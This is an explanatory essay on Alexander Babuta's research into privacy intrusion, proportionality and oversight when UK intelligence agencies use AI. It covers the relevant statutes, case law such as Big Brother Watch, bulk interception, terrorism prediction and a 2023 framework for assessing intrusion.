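# Alexander Babuta on privacy, intrusion and oversight when UK security agencies use AI

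## Who Babuta is and which UK laws his argument concerns

Alexander Babuta is a British researcher who studies how intelligence agencies and police forces use artificial intelligence (AI). He argues that the agencies need AI to make sense of the data they hold and to keep pace with hostile states, but that using it can intrude further on people's private lives. UK law deals with intrusion mainly at the point where an agency collects data. Babuta therefore thinks the agencies have to reassess the intrusion whenever they apply a new kind of analysis to data they already have.

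Babuta did most of this work with others. Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva (2020) give the fullest statement of it in *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, a paper they wrote for GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency.

### Career and main works

Babuta studied linguistics as an undergraduate, then took a master's in crime science at University College London, with a dissertation on how data science could help police officers judge the risk to missing children. He later became a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. According to RUSI's biography page, *Alexander Babuta*, he led its GCHQ-sponsored project on AI in 2019/20. He left in February 2021 to become AI Futures Lead at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body. While at RUSI, he also worked on a doctorate about data-driven ways of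 assessing the risk that someone will commit violence. The 2020 paper returns to that subject, and its authors doubt that AI can usefully predict what an individual will do.

He then joined the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. In June 2022 the institute opened the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) to inform UK security policy (techUK, *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security*, 2022). By April 2024 Babuta was director of CETaS, the institute's Director of National Security and Policy, and chair of the Essex Police Data Ethics Committee. All three roles are listed in the author notes to *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a report he wrote with three others.

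Babuta's first relevant work is *A New Generation of Intelligence*, a short commentary he wrote alone for RUSI in February 2019. It quotes Paul Killworth of GCHQ on the need for a public debate about AI and machine learning that would win the agencies "public consent". A year later Babuta and Marion Oswald, a legal academic and solicitor, published a RUSI paper on data analytics and algorithms in policing in England and Wales. The GCHQ paper followed in April 2020, with Oswald and Ardi Janjeva, then a research analyst at RUSI, as co-authors. At CETaS, Babuta wrote a December 2022 report with Anna Knack and Richard Carter on what intelligence analysts need before they can trust a machine learning system. The 2024 report, with Megan Hughes, Carter and the diplomat Amy Harland, covers how analysts should explain AI's uncertainties to the ministers and senior officials who act on their assessments.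 GCHQ paid for that report too, jointly with the Joint Intelligence Organisation, the government's central assessment staff, according to the UK government's news story *Alan Turing Institute* (2024). Babuta has also written on civilian policy, including an article on AI regulation in the United Kingdom that appears on Internet Policy Review's author page, *Alexander Babuta*.

Babuta was not an author of the 2023 CETaS report *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, though it is easy to credit to him by mistake. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) wrote it and developed the method it proposes for assessing intrusion. The report takes up the same problem as the 2020 paper, which it cites and which two of the three co-wrote with Babuta.

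### How the 2020 paper came about

GCHQ asked RUSI for an independent study to inform future policy on AI in national security. The authors reviewed the published literature and consulted people from the intelligence agencies, other government departments, police forces, military organisations, private companies, universities and civil society. Most of the study's content comes from confidential interviews and focus groups with people in the national security community. The authors warn that they cannot always give a specific source for a finding. They also say that they omitted or "sanitised" some sensitive content in consultation with the project's partners, and that these changes did not affect their conclusions.

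Readers have to take that last assurance on trust. GCHQ's sponsorship makes little difference where Babuta and colleagues describe the law, because they cite statutes and judgments that anyone can look up. But much of their evidence on what the agencies could gain from AI, and on how far internal checks can be relied on, comes from people with a stake in the answer, and outsiders cannot go back to the interviews. The 2023 report by Janjeva and colleagues has a similar weakness. They spoke to 14 people between September 2022 and January 2023, and they concede that the sample was small and included few academics.

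The case for AI in the 2020 paper starts from the sheer volume of digital data. It adds other difficulties that the barrister David Anderson (now Lord Anderson) had described in his 2015 review of surveillance powers, such as widespread encryption and the scattering of communications across many service providers. The authors see three broad uses for AI:

- automating office work, including some of the work of checking that staff comply with the law
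- detecting malicious software and abnormal traffic on computer networks
- helping analysts with intelligence material, for example by translating speech, sorting intercepted data or drawing together what an agency holds on one person

For the last of these they favour "augmented intelligence", in which AI gathers and flags information and a human analyst makes the judgement.

They also point to the threat from hostile states, the most capable of which they think have likely built, or are building, AI tools for attack. Babuta made the same case to the Financial Times when the paper came out, in remarks that RUSI reproduced in *UK intelligence urged to step up AI use to counter cyber threats* (2020). Unless the agencies could "innovate and adapt in a controlled way", he said, there was a risk "that we won't be able to keep pace with other hostile actors". The word "controlled" reflects his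 view that the agencies should adopt AI under rules they can apply in daily work.

### The statutes

Two older Acts define the agencies' functions. The Security Service Act 1989 covers MI5, the domestic security service. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 covers GCHQ and the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6). Under both Acts, an agency may obtain and disclose information only as far as its functions require.

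The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 (IPA) governs most digital surveillance. It covers:

- interception, which means obtaining the content of communications on their way from sender to recipient
- equipment interference, or hacking into phones, computers and networks
- communications data, the record of who contacted whom, when and from where
- bulk data, meaning large datasets most of which concern people of no intelligence interest

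The government kept equipment interference and the bulk powers secret until 2015. Parliament gave them a public legal basis in 2016, and in exchange the agencies accepted closer supervision than any private company faces over its use of data.

Section 2 of the IPA sets out general duties in relation to privacy. A public authority deciding on a warrant, authorisation or notice must consider, among other things, whether it could reasonably achieve its aim by "other less intrusive means". The duty applies when the authority makes that decision, which makes the statute awkward for AI because an agency may acquire a new analytical tool years after it acquired the data.

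An earlier statute, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA), still governs some covert work. It covers informants and undercover officers, whom the law calls covert human intelligence sources. It also covers "directed" surveillance, such as secretly following a suspect in the street, and "intrusive" surveillance, which takes place inside a home or private vehicle. RIPA uses "intrusive" as a technical term, so a search through someone's messages can intrude deeply on their private life without counting as intrusive surveillance.

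Codes of practice and the agencies' internal policies set more detailed rules under both Acts. Part 4 of the Data Protection Act 2018 adds a separate data protection regime for the intelligence services. National security certificates exempt the services from parts of this regime, but they must still use personal data lawfully and keep it secure.

### Article 8 and the proportionality test

The Human Rights Act 1998 underlies these statutes and brings the European Convention on Human Rights into UK law. Article 8 of the Convention protects private and family life, the home and correspondence, and "privacy intrusion" in this debate means interference with that right. Unlike the ban on torture in Article 3, this right is qualified, so the state may interfere with it if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society".

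Babuta and colleagues point out that Articles 2 and 3 of the Convention, on the right to life and on torture and ill-treatment, also oblige a state to take reasonable measures within its powers against risks to people's safety. They write that one could therefore argue that the agencies have a positive duty to adopt technology that would help them protect the public, but they do not develop the argument. The judgment they cite, *Tagayeva v Russia* (2017), arose from the Beslan school siege and was based on what the authorities failed to do about a danger they had reason to expect. That falls well short of a general duty to adopt better technology, and even an agency under such a duty would still have to comply with Article 8 when using it.

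Two requirements do most of the work when someone asks whether an interference is lawful. Necessity means that the agency needs the measure for a lawful purpose such as national security. Proportionality means that the aim justifies the intrusion and that the intrusion goes no further than the aim requires. For proportionality the UK courts use a test that the Supreme Court set out in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No. 2)* in 2013, a case about financial restrictions on an Iranian bank. It has four questions:

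1. Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to that objective?
3. Could the authority have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the objective?
4. Given all this, and how serious the consequences are, is the measure fair both to the individual whose rights it limits and to the wider community?

Suppose MI5 wants to intercept the phone calls of someone it suspects of planning an attack. Preventing an attack easily satisfies the first question. The second depends on whether there is reason to think the suspect uses that phone to discuss the plan. The third, which closely resembles the section 2 duty in the IPA, is whether a list of the numbers the suspect called would have been enough. A measure that passes these three can still fail the fourth, for instance if the calls would expose a great deal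 about the suspect's family and add little to what MI5 already knows. Lawyers use the term "collateral intrusion" for intrusion on people who, like the family here, are not the target.

None of the questions has a numerical answer. Janjeva and colleagues quote an interviewee who calls the law "an art not a science". They also cite the legal scholar Murray on the practical difficulty this creates, since officials must apply the test before they act, but most of what is known about its meaning comes from later rulings by courts and regulators. There are decades of rulings on a familiar technique such as a phone tap, but there may be none on a new analytical method. Under Babuta's proposals for reassessment, which concern this situation, officials would have to apply the test largely unaided.

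### Who authorises and who inspects

For the most intrusive powers in the IPA, a minister's decision is not enough. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must also approve the warrant. The commissioners belong to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which is independent of the agencies. Janjeva and colleagues set out the division of labour as it stood in 2023:

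| Power | Part of the IPA | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted interception | 2 | IPCO |
| Communications data | 3 | Office for Communications Data Authorisations |
| Targeted equipment interference | 5 | IPCO |
| Bulk warrants | 6 | IPCO |
| Bulk personal datasets | 7 | IPCO |

Bulk personal datasets are collections of information about individuals, most of whom are unlikely ever to interest an intelligence agency. A 2024 amending Act has since changed some of the rules for them.

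IPCO's second statutory job is to inspect how the agencies use their powers. Inspection happens after an agency acts and can cover how it handles the data, so it is better suited to examining analysis than approval, which concerns a particular request beforehand. Babuta and colleagues want IPCO to do more on AI, and their proposals build on this inspection role. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee and the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation also contribute to oversight, but neither approves warrants.

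### Bulk interception in three steps

Bulk interception shows where analysis fits in. The best public account of it is in Anderson's *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016), which describes GCHQ's practice at that time and which Babuta and colleagues summarise.

**Collection.** A communications cable carries traffic over many channels, called "bearers". GCHQ staff choose which bearers to intercept based on how much intelligence value they expect the traffic to have.

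**Filtering.** Automated systems go through the traffic on the chosen bearers. They keep communications that may be valuable and discard those least likely to be.

**Selection for examination.** GCHQ runs queries on what is left. A simple query relates to an individual target, while a complex one combines several criteria. There are often still too many results to read, even for known targets, so analysts use their experience to pick the items most likely to matter and examine only those.

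AI could help filter data and sort query results, and Babuta and colleagues expect it to find connections across several bulk datasets faster than people can. Janjeva and colleagues note that an agency may also analyse data to identify further sources, which it then sets out to collect. A better analytical tool can therefore lead to more collection, which may require a new warrant.

In its annual report for 2018, IPCO wrote that it was confident analysts do not review the majority of data from bulk collection, although computers screen it automatically against set criteria. For most people whose communications GCHQ intercepts in bulk, that screening is the only examination, and lawyers disagree about whether it meaningfully intrudes on their privacy.

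## Whether analysis by a machine intrudes on privacy

In the 2020 paper, Babuta and colleagues describe two opposing views of how using AI to screen intercepted messages affects privacy. One is that AI protects privacy because analysts read fewer people's messages. The other is that a machine reading messages is as intrusive as a person reading them.

### The two positions

The argument that AI reduces intrusion has four steps:

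1. A person suffers intrusion mainly when another human being looks at their private information.
2. AI can sort data before an analyst sees it, so analysts look at less.
3. AI can pick out relevant material more precisely, so less of what analysts look at concerns people who are not targets.
4. AI therefore reduces intrusion, and collateral intrusion in particular.

Babuta and colleagues don't state the first step of the argument, but the argument fails without it because the software still goes through everything. They also quote a 2015 report by the US National Research Council on how automated systems can isolate collected data, restrict the queries staff run and audit what staff do with the results. These controls on people's access to data make a good case for automation, but they don't show that analysis by a machine is harmless.

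The opposing argument is shorter:

1. Intrusion arises when the state collects, stores and processes personal information.
2. Software can do all of this as well as people can.
3. Replacing an analyst with an algorithm therefore leaves the intrusion as great as before.

In a 2019 article on how spies use AI, which the paper quotes, Ronja Kniep argues that if automatic collection and storage already violate privacy, algorithmic analysis that goes beyond a keyword search must violate it more. This does not follow from the argument above, under which the method of processing is irrelevant. It would follow only with the further premise that analysis is more intrusive when it reveals more.

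That premise is plausible. An agency that learns only that a message lacks the word "detonator" learns almost nothing about the sender. But if its software concludes that the sender is depressed, in debt and about to leave the country, the agency holds quite personal information, even if nobody has read it yet.

Babuta's emphasis changed between 2019 and 2020. In his 2019 RUSI commentary, *A New Generation of Intelligence*, he suggested that many national security uses of AI might prove less controversial than people expect, because AI can reduce the volume of personal data that analysts need to review. He noted that the IPA contains no safeguards specific to AI, but he did not discuss whether analysis by a machine might itself intrude on privacy.

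A year later he and his co-authors repeated this benefit, but qualified it with "arguably" and included the opposing view. They concluded from European case law that nobody should assume automated processing is inherently less intrusive than human review. The 2020 paper still lists reduced human review as an advantage of AI, for instance when software transcribes intercepted speech, so he had not reversed his position. The change may be partly due to the paper's greater length and Oswald's legal expertise.

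### An invented example: filtering a million messages

Suppose, using invented figures, that GCHQ holds one million intercepted messages. A keyword query returns 2,000 of them, and analysts read them all. GCHQ then replaces the query with a classifier, a machine learning system that sorts items into categories, here "of interest" and "not of interest". The classifier analyses all one million messages and flags 500 for analysts to read.

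| | Keyword query | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the software goes through | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| What it works out about each one | Whether it contains the keyword | How closely its content and context resemble those of messages that proved useful before |
| Messages analysts read | 2,000 | 500 |

The classifier reduces human reading by three quarters. This is clearly better for privacy if only human reading matters, but it changes nothing if the method is irrelevant, because the software processed a million messages both times.

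Neither accounts for the 999,500 messages that the classifier does not flag. The keyword query checked each one for a string of letters, whereas the classifier assessed its meaning and gave it a score. If GCHQ deletes the scores at once, the senders lose little privacy, but if it keeps them, it has a new piece of information about every message that it can later combine with other information.

The reduction in human reading may not last either. Analysts who used to read 2,000 messages now have time to spare. If GCHQ runs the classifier on four million messages instead of one million, and it flags them at the same rate, analysts will again read 2,000. The deeper analysis will then cover four times as many messages as the keyword query did.

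### Why the 2020 paper urges caution

The paper gives this growth in scale as one reason for caution. AI may let an agency process material that it previously lacked the technology or staff to process, and may draw an analyst's attention to data that would otherwise have gone unread. Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns*, a report on a CETaS event in 2025, also warns that AI could extend investigations to far more people than was possible before. Babuta and colleagues want the agencies to weigh the extra processing against any gain in the effectiveness of the analysis, rather than reject AI because of it.

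Another reason is that a machine's analysis, even if it intrudes only slightly in itself, may lead to a much more serious "mistaken intrusion" if an agency acts on a wrong result. In the example, the classifier might wrongly flag a harmless person's message, leading MI5 to seek a warrant for that person's phone calls. But analysts make mistakes too, and the 2,000 messages from the keyword query might include far more harmless ones than the classifier's 500. The important comparison is which method causes more wrongful action, but the paper gives no figures on that. The authors accept that AI could be the more proportionate choice if it identified threats more effectively.

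Babuta and his co-authors are also concerned about algorithmic profiling, which they write "could be considered inherently more intrusive than manual analysis". While a keyword search finds what people wrote, a profile combines many pieces of data to infer things they may never have told anyone. If the inference is right, the agency has learned something private, and if it is wrong, the person may remain under false suspicion. The paper cites a 2018 report by Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab on the stigma that groups can face when officials label them a "risk".

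Defenders of profiling often reply that human judgement is also biased. This is a fair answer to a complaint about discrimination, but it doesn't address how much a profile reveals. A better reply is that an analyst could compile the same profile by hand, though only for a handful of suspects. The labour involved used to protect everyone else, and software largely removes that protection. The reliability of such profiles as predictions is a separate issue, relevant to whether an agency needs them at all.

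Babuta and colleagues also warn of cumulative intrusion, in which several systems together reveal more than any of them would alone. Suppose one system transcribes phone calls, another identifies the speakers by voice and a third maps who knows whom. Each has a modest function, but when connected they give the agency a searchable record of who said what to whom. The authors cite Lord Anderson's 2015 review, which compared intrusions into privacy to environmental damage because each may be hard to detect but together they can do serious harm. They want the agencies to monitor the combined effect of their automated systems. This is difficult because officials usually justify one warrant or query at a time, and a series of individually reasonable decisions can add up to a level of intrusion that nobody has approved.

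### What the courts decided

In 2017 Liberty, a civil liberties organisation, asked the High Court to declare the bulk powers in the IPA incompatible with human rights law. The government did not deny that obtaining and keeping data interferes with the right to private life. According to the judgment in *Liberty v SSHD & SSFCA* (Singh and Holgate, 2019), the government's lawyers argued that there is no "meaningful" intrusion until an agency selects data for examination. Liberty replied that this argument contradicted decades of rulings by the European Court of Human Rights, and called it "dangerous and artificial".

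Liberty also argued that gathering data can do harm even if nobody reads it, because people who know that the state may be gathering their data may change how they search the internet or what they keep on their phones. The High Court dismissed the human rights claim in July 2019, but Liberty had already postponed several of its arguments until the Grand Chamber, which hears the Strasbourg court's most important cases, ruled in a parallel case.

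In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on bulk interception under RIPA. The government again argued that interference was minimal unless a communication reached an index from which analysts could choose items to read. It said everything else was either discarded almost immediately or held for a few days at most in an "amorphous soup" of data. The applicants answered that the data was more like a well-indexed library. They added that, as machine learning advanced, storing and electronically processing data could be highly intrusive even if nobody looked at it.

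The government's own evidence weakened its argument. GCHQ could keep unselected communications data for several months, rather than discarding it after a few days, because analysts needed time to piece together small items that might reveal an unknown threat. The judges observed that bulk communications data can "paint an intimate picture of a person" through their contacts, movements and browsing. Communications data also suits automated analysis because it has a regular structure that computers can search for patterns.

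The Court held that Article 8 applies at every stage of bulk interception and that the interference with privacy increases as the process goes on. It accepted that intercepting communications and immediately discarding some of them is not a "particularly significant" interference. But merely storing information about someone's private life is an interference, and automatic processing increases the need for safeguards. That need is greatest at the end, when an agency analyses information about a particular person or an analyst examines the content of messages.

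The Court's approach partly supports each side of the debate about machines. It takes into account processing that no human sees, but does not treat all processing as equally intrusive. In the example, all one million messages would fall under Article 8, and the 500 that analysts read would need the strongest protection.

It is less clear how the Court would treat the classifier's work on the rest. When the judges described automated searching, they had in mind selectors (search terms such as an email address) and more complex queries. A classifier works at the same early stage, but if it builds a profile of a named individual, it is analysing information about a particular person, which the Court associates with the end of the process.

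The UK lost the case on bulk interception. The vote was unanimous, according to the press release *UK surveillance regime* (2021). The Court accepted bulk interception in principle but found three faults in the old law:

- no body independent of the government authorised the interception
- applications for warrants did not state the categories of search terms
- nobody inside the agency had to approve search terms linked to an individual before analysts used them

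It also required states to assess necessity and proportionality at each stage of the process, which gives some legal support to Babuta's call for reassessment when agencies change how they analyse data.

Duroy and Scheinin (2026), in *National Security as Exception*, think the judgment did privacy more harm than good. They argue that the Court has effectively stopped asking whether mass surveillance is proportionate and instead checks whether a state follows the right procedures. On their account, a government can keep an extremely intrusive system as long as it adds the safeguards on the Court's list. If they are right, the holding that automated stages interfere with Article 8 still stands, but it may restrain the agencies less than it first appears to.

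Later events in the UK give their criticism some support. The IPA had already replaced the relevant part of RIPA, and it dealt with the first of the three faults by requiring a judicial commissioner to approve warrants. In *Civil Liberties v SSHD* (2023), the Court of Appeal rejected most of Liberty's challenge to the new Act. It held, among other things, that the Act's safeguards on the criteria for choosing material to examine were adequate. Liberty won on one point, because no public document set out the safeguards for sharing bulk personal datasets with foreign states. The court also sent a question about journalists' material back to the High Court. None of the eight grounds of appeal concerned AI, so the court did not have to decide how much a new kind of analysis adds to the intrusion.

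### Whether a trained model still holds personal data

The rule that storing personal data is itself an interference is hard to apply once an agency has used the data to train a model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the data. Babuta and colleagues report that academics disagree about whether an agency that later deletes the data but keeps the model is still storing personal data.

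The disagreement starts from two kinds of attack. An attacker can use a model to estimate its training data, which is called "model inversion", or to work out whether a particular person's data was included, which is called "membership inference". Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards argue that a model vulnerable to these attacks is itself a set of personal data, much like a file in which codes replace people's names. Mark Leiser and Francien Dechesne disagree, saying that a model contains only correlations between numbers and that any re-identification is the work of a skilled human using the model as a tool.

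The answer would affect how long an agency may keep a model, how it classifies it and who may handle it. The 2020 paper does not choose between the two views. It notes that the agencies would run their models in secure surroundings, where outsiders would find them harder to attack. This reduces the risk of a leak but does not settle whether the agency itself still holds the data. An intelligence agency also employs the kind of skilled people whom Leiser and Dechesne have in mind.

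The European Court of Human Rights held in *Big Brother Watch* that storing private information is an interference even if the information is in code that only a few people with the right technology can interpret. This also counts somewhat against Leiser and Dechesne. They could answer that a coded file still contains the information, whereas a model never contained it. That answer looks weak for a model that has memorised some of its training examples.

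Technical measures can reduce the problem. The paper mentions differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the results but usually makes them less accurate. Another option is homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to analyse data without decrypting it. How much protection a model needs depends on its type, how vulnerable it is to these attacks and where the agency uses it.

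### What the public thinks

Babuta wrote in 2019 that the agencies would need public trust to use AI, but there was little evidence then about how people in the UK regarded automated analysis. Powell, Oswald and Janjeva (2025) sought that evidence for CETaS in *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing*, which combined a 33-person citizens' panel with a survey. Babuta was not an author. The polling company Savanta interviewed 3,035 UK adults online in October and November 2024, along with a separate booster sample of 519 people aged 18 to 24 (*Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security*, 2025).

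Support for the agencies' use of data was strong overall, but significantly lower among young adults and vulnerable adults, and for purposes other than live operations. Powell and colleagues found that the public did not regard automated processing as inherently less intrusive than processing by people, a question on which the government and Liberty disagreed. Respondents cared as much about accuracy and fairness as about intrusion, which fits the 2020 paper's concern with errors and profiling.

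The survey counts against the reassurance in the RUSI commentary, since an agency should not expect to satisfy the public by saying "only a computer looked at your messages". But a survey cannot settle a point of law, and many of these respondents knew little about the agencies or their oversight. The public's top priority was robust oversight, and Powell and colleagues think trust would probably rise significantly if more people knew about the oversight that already exists.

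## Necessity and proportionality after data has been collected

Babuta and colleagues want an agency to reassess necessity and proportionality when it applies AI to data it already holds, because AI can change how much that data reveals.

Airline bookings show why this might matter. An analyst who looks up one suspect's flights learns where that suspect went, but software that compares every passenger's bookings can work out who regularly travels together, who has started a relationship and who has changed their routine. The agency holds the same records under the same warrant in both cases, but the minister and the judge who approved the warrant may have considered only the lookup.

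The surveillance expert Eric Kind had already pointed out this gap in March 2016, when he gave evidence to the House of Commons committee examining the bill that became the IPA. He described an "intermediary stage" between the collection of data and its review by an analyst, and said that the processing done there might need its own safeguards. In 2018 IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, which advises on how changing technology affects privacy, warned that the spread of AI would make it harder to know what analysis an agency had done. The panel wrote that the intrusion from holding data is "not a fixed impact", because it depends on whose data it is and what else the agency can combine it with. The panel therefore thought constant reassessment essential.

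Lord Anderson's *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023) describes a real case in which GCHQ applied new analysis to old data. Its researchers used bulk personal datasets to build a search model that looks for key words in English and a foreign language at the same time. GCHQ then ran the model on data it had obtained under other warrants, so that analysts could sort documents in languages they cannot read. By the 2020 paper's reasoning, GCHQ would have to justify both using personal data to build the model and carrying out the searches that the model made possible.

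### Checks that already apply

Babuta and colleagues concede that the agencies still face limits on how they use data once they hold it. They quote IPCO's annual report for 2018, which says that GCHQ analysts must explain in writing why each query of bulk data is necessary and proportionate. IPCO found that these explanations met the required standard.

Section 152 of the IPA allows an agency to select material from bulk interception for examination only if this is necessary and proportionate "in all the circumstances". Janjeva and colleagues infer that the agency must make this judgement every time it selects material, whether a person or software examines it. If they are right, the law already requires much of what the 2020 paper recommends.

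An analyst who states the reason for a query may say little about the tool behind it. A classifier that scores every intercepted message does so before the analyst types anything, in Kind's intermediary stage. An analyst who sees only the top results is badly placed to judge whether scoring everyone else's messages was proportionate.

The statements have also become less specific. By 2023, according to Lord Anderson, the agencies could use one record to justify a whole role or task involving bulk personal datasets, so staff no longer had to write a new justification each time they used the data. The agencies told him that even this produced vast numbers of near-identical records and could become a "cut-and-paste exercise" that did not protect privacy. They had an interest in saying so, because they wanted to drop the requirement for some datasets, but their complaint still weakens the reassurance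 that Babuta and colleagues took from IPCO's finding.

The 2020 paper's proposal for reassessment is also difficult to apply. If every software update triggers a reassessment, officials will soon be copying the previous one, but if only major changes do, somebody has to decide what counts as major. A faster version of an existing keyword search probably doesn't, whereas a tool that infers people's relationships or intentions does. The paper leaves that decision to the agencies' internal processes and does not ask for a new kind of warrant.

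### Predicting who will become a terrorist

The authors concluded that it was "neither feasible nor desirable" to build AI systems that predict the behaviour of individuals, for example to assess who might commit a terrorist attack.

Since the 1950s, studies in many fields have found that statistical forecasts are usually more accurate than unstructured professional judgement. Babuta and colleagues reviewed this evidence but argue that average accuracy is misleading when the question is about one person. They add that methods that leave room for professional judgement assess the risk of violence better than statistics alone. They also cite a large collaborative study of life outcomes, in which the best machine learning predictions were only slightly better than a simple benchmark.

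Terrorism is even harder to predict because attacks are rare, which leaves few past cases to learn from, and attackers differ widely in background, behaviour and motive. The paper quotes the legal scholar John Monahan, who concluded that research had largely failed to find valid risk factors for terrorism, and that individual risk assessment was impossible without them.

Lord Anderson was more optimistic. The paper also quotes his 2019 review of how MI5 and the police had responded to the 2017 attacks, in which he wrote that behavioural analytics was "here to stay". He thought it might even identify suspects unknown to the authorities. He distinguished signs of an imminent attack, such as trying to obtain a gun, from general signs, such as personal frustration, and thought the general signs might be useful when applied to people already under suspicion.

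An invented example shows why that distinction matters. In a population of one million, ten people are plotting an attack. A tool correctly flags 90% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore finds nine of the ten plotters, but also flags about 10,000 innocent people.

| Who the tool screens | Wrongly flags | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a plotter |
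|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million people | 1% | 9 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| One million people | 0.1% | 9 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 110 |
| 1,000 existing suspects, including all ten plotters | 1% | 9 | About 10 | About 1 in 2 |

In the top row, the tool is right about 99% of the people it screens, but a tool that flagged nobody would be right about 99.999% of them. This is why the authors call overall accuracy misleading.

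The tool has some value because it narrows the group that contains nine of the plotters from a million people to about 10,000. But if each flag took an hour to check, one analyst would need about six years to check them all, and each check would be a further intrusion. Human judges with the same error rates would create the same problem.

To pass the four-question proportionality test, such a tool must serve an important enough aim, and preventing terrorism is one. The tool must also be connected to that aim, which depends on whether its predictions beat chance. Monahan doubted that such predictions do. The invented tool would meet this requirement because its flags raise the odds of finding a plotter about ninetyfold, but a real agency would need evidence for its figures.

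The agency could cite the High Court's 2019 judgment on the IPA to argue that nothing less intrusive would do. According to the 2020 paper, the court accepted that an agency with no initial lead sometimes has no practicable alternative to searching bulk personal datasets for patterns. That helps to justify holding the data, but it does not show that the agency needs to score every individual when it could look for a specific pattern, such as purchases of bomb-making materials.

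The hardest part is balancing the individual against the community. The courts have not approached this by adding up 10,000 intrusions and setting them against the lives at risk. In *Bridges* (2020), a case about live facial recognition by South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal held that a negligible impact on one person does not become weightier because other people are affected too: "It is not a question of simple multiplication." The police lost the case on other grounds. Janjeva and colleagues note the academic criticism that this approach does not account for the effects of placing a large part of the population under surveillance.

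*Bridges* offers little support for an agency using the hypothetical tool, because the court was dealing with people whose faces did not match anyone on a watchlist. Being flagged as a possible terrorist has more than a negligible impact, particularly if the flag leads to a warrant or an arrest. Proportionality therefore depends heavily on what the agency does with a flag. A brief look at existing records is far easier to justify than intercepting someone's calls.

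Analysts may not want the tool to be more cautious, either. In a 2022 report that Janjeva and colleagues quote, Babuta, Anna Knack and Richard Carter found that analysts generally regard a missed threat as the worst error. They become more willing to accept false alarms when time is short or the stakes are high. That is understandable, but false alarms mostly harm the people wrongly flagged.

Babuta and colleagues instead prefer augmented intelligence, in which software flags items for an analyst and gives nobody a risk score. It starts with people the agency already has some reason to investigate, as in the bottom row of the table, and leaves the judgement about intent to someone who can consider the context. They cite support from Cressida Dick, then head of the Metropolitan Police, and from Palantir, a data company that sells this kind of software. Neither offered evidence that it produces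 better decisions.

The boundary is also less clear than the two names suggest. Software that selects which items deserve attention also makes predictions, though about a document's relevance rather than what someone will do. If it keeps selecting items that make a person look dangerous, the analyst may reach the same conclusion that a risk score would have given. The authors warn that the software could screen out details that matter in a particular case because they were not statistically significant in past ones.

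Their verdict on prediction dates from April 2020, when their example of rapid progress in language software was GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced the year before. Some of their reasons depend on the AI of that time. The weak results on life outcomes came from the methods then available. The worry about lost context applies more to statistical models that use a fixed list of variables than to current language models, which can process an entire case file.

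Terrorism would still be rare if the technology improved. For half of the flags to be right, the hypothetical tool could wrongly flag only nine people in the million. Better AI might come closer to that, but an agency would struggle to prove it, because it would need a good number of known plotters to test how many the tool catches. The case for human responsibility would also hold even if AI made fewer mistakes than people, because it rests on who should answer for a decision.

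### The 2023 framework

The 2020 paper says agencies should reassess intrusion but gives officials little help in doing so. Janjeva and colleagues, working without Babuta, tried to provide that help in their 2023 CETaS report. One of them, the computer scientist Muffy Calder, chaired the IPCO panel whose warning the 2020 paper quoted.

Their 14 participants, from government agencies, law enforcement and outside legal practice, considered three fictitious cases in which an official has to judge necessity and proportionality. The authors combined what they learned with the panel's earlier work and produced a list of questions under six headings:

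| Factor | Example of what an official should consider |
|---|---|
| Datasets | Whether less data would do, or anonymised or synthetic data for training |
| Results | Whether errors could lead to harm, and whether anyone will act on the results alone |
| Human inspection | Whether staff can realistically check as much as the tool will flag |
| Tool design | Whether the tool automates an existing process or creates a new capability |
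| Data management | Who has access, and how long the agency keeps each dataset |
| Timelines and resources | How urgent and serious the potential harm is |

The questions cover the whole life of a tool, from gathering training data to using the results. Asking the one about human inspection of the invented tool would reveal the problem of 10,000 flags. The one about new capabilities gives a rough way to decide which changes warrant a fresh assessment.

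The framework also covers a trade-off that the 2020 paper barely discusses. An agency may have to collect and keep personal data now to train a system that will let it collect less later. Janjeva and colleagues think officials should be able to take this future benefit into account, provided the agency later measures whether the reduction happened. Without that condition, an agency could defend almost any collection of training data by promising to collect less in future.

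Janjeva and colleagues intend the framework to supplement the existing authorisation process. They acknowledge that the list is not exhaustive, does not deal in detail with the public's expectations of privacy, and does not produce a verdict of "proportionate" or "not proportionate". Several participants, especially lawyers, distrusted numerical scoring, and one feared that it would give "false confidence". Janjeva and colleagues also pass on a warning from the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, that an agency cannot excuse a breach of the law by having recorded it as a risk.

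Another weakness is that the people answering the questions may already want the tool. The report cites research suggesting that assessments made before a decision can reinforce the assumptions behind it, and a study in which legal experts' policy preferences appeared to affect their judgements of proportionality. The authors hope that structured questions will make officials challenge their assumptions, but this had not been established in 2023, when their main recommendation was that agencies should adopt the framework and find out whether it helps.

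### The Anderson review and the 2024 Act

In January 2023 the government asked Lord Anderson to examine proposed changes to the IPA. His review came close to the 2020 paper's argument. He wrote that the Act's focus on how agencies acquire or retain bulk data "may need to evolve" towards how they use it, including the AI techniques they apply to it. But he raised this as a matter for future legislation. The change he was asked to consider first would loosen the rules on some bulk personal datasets.

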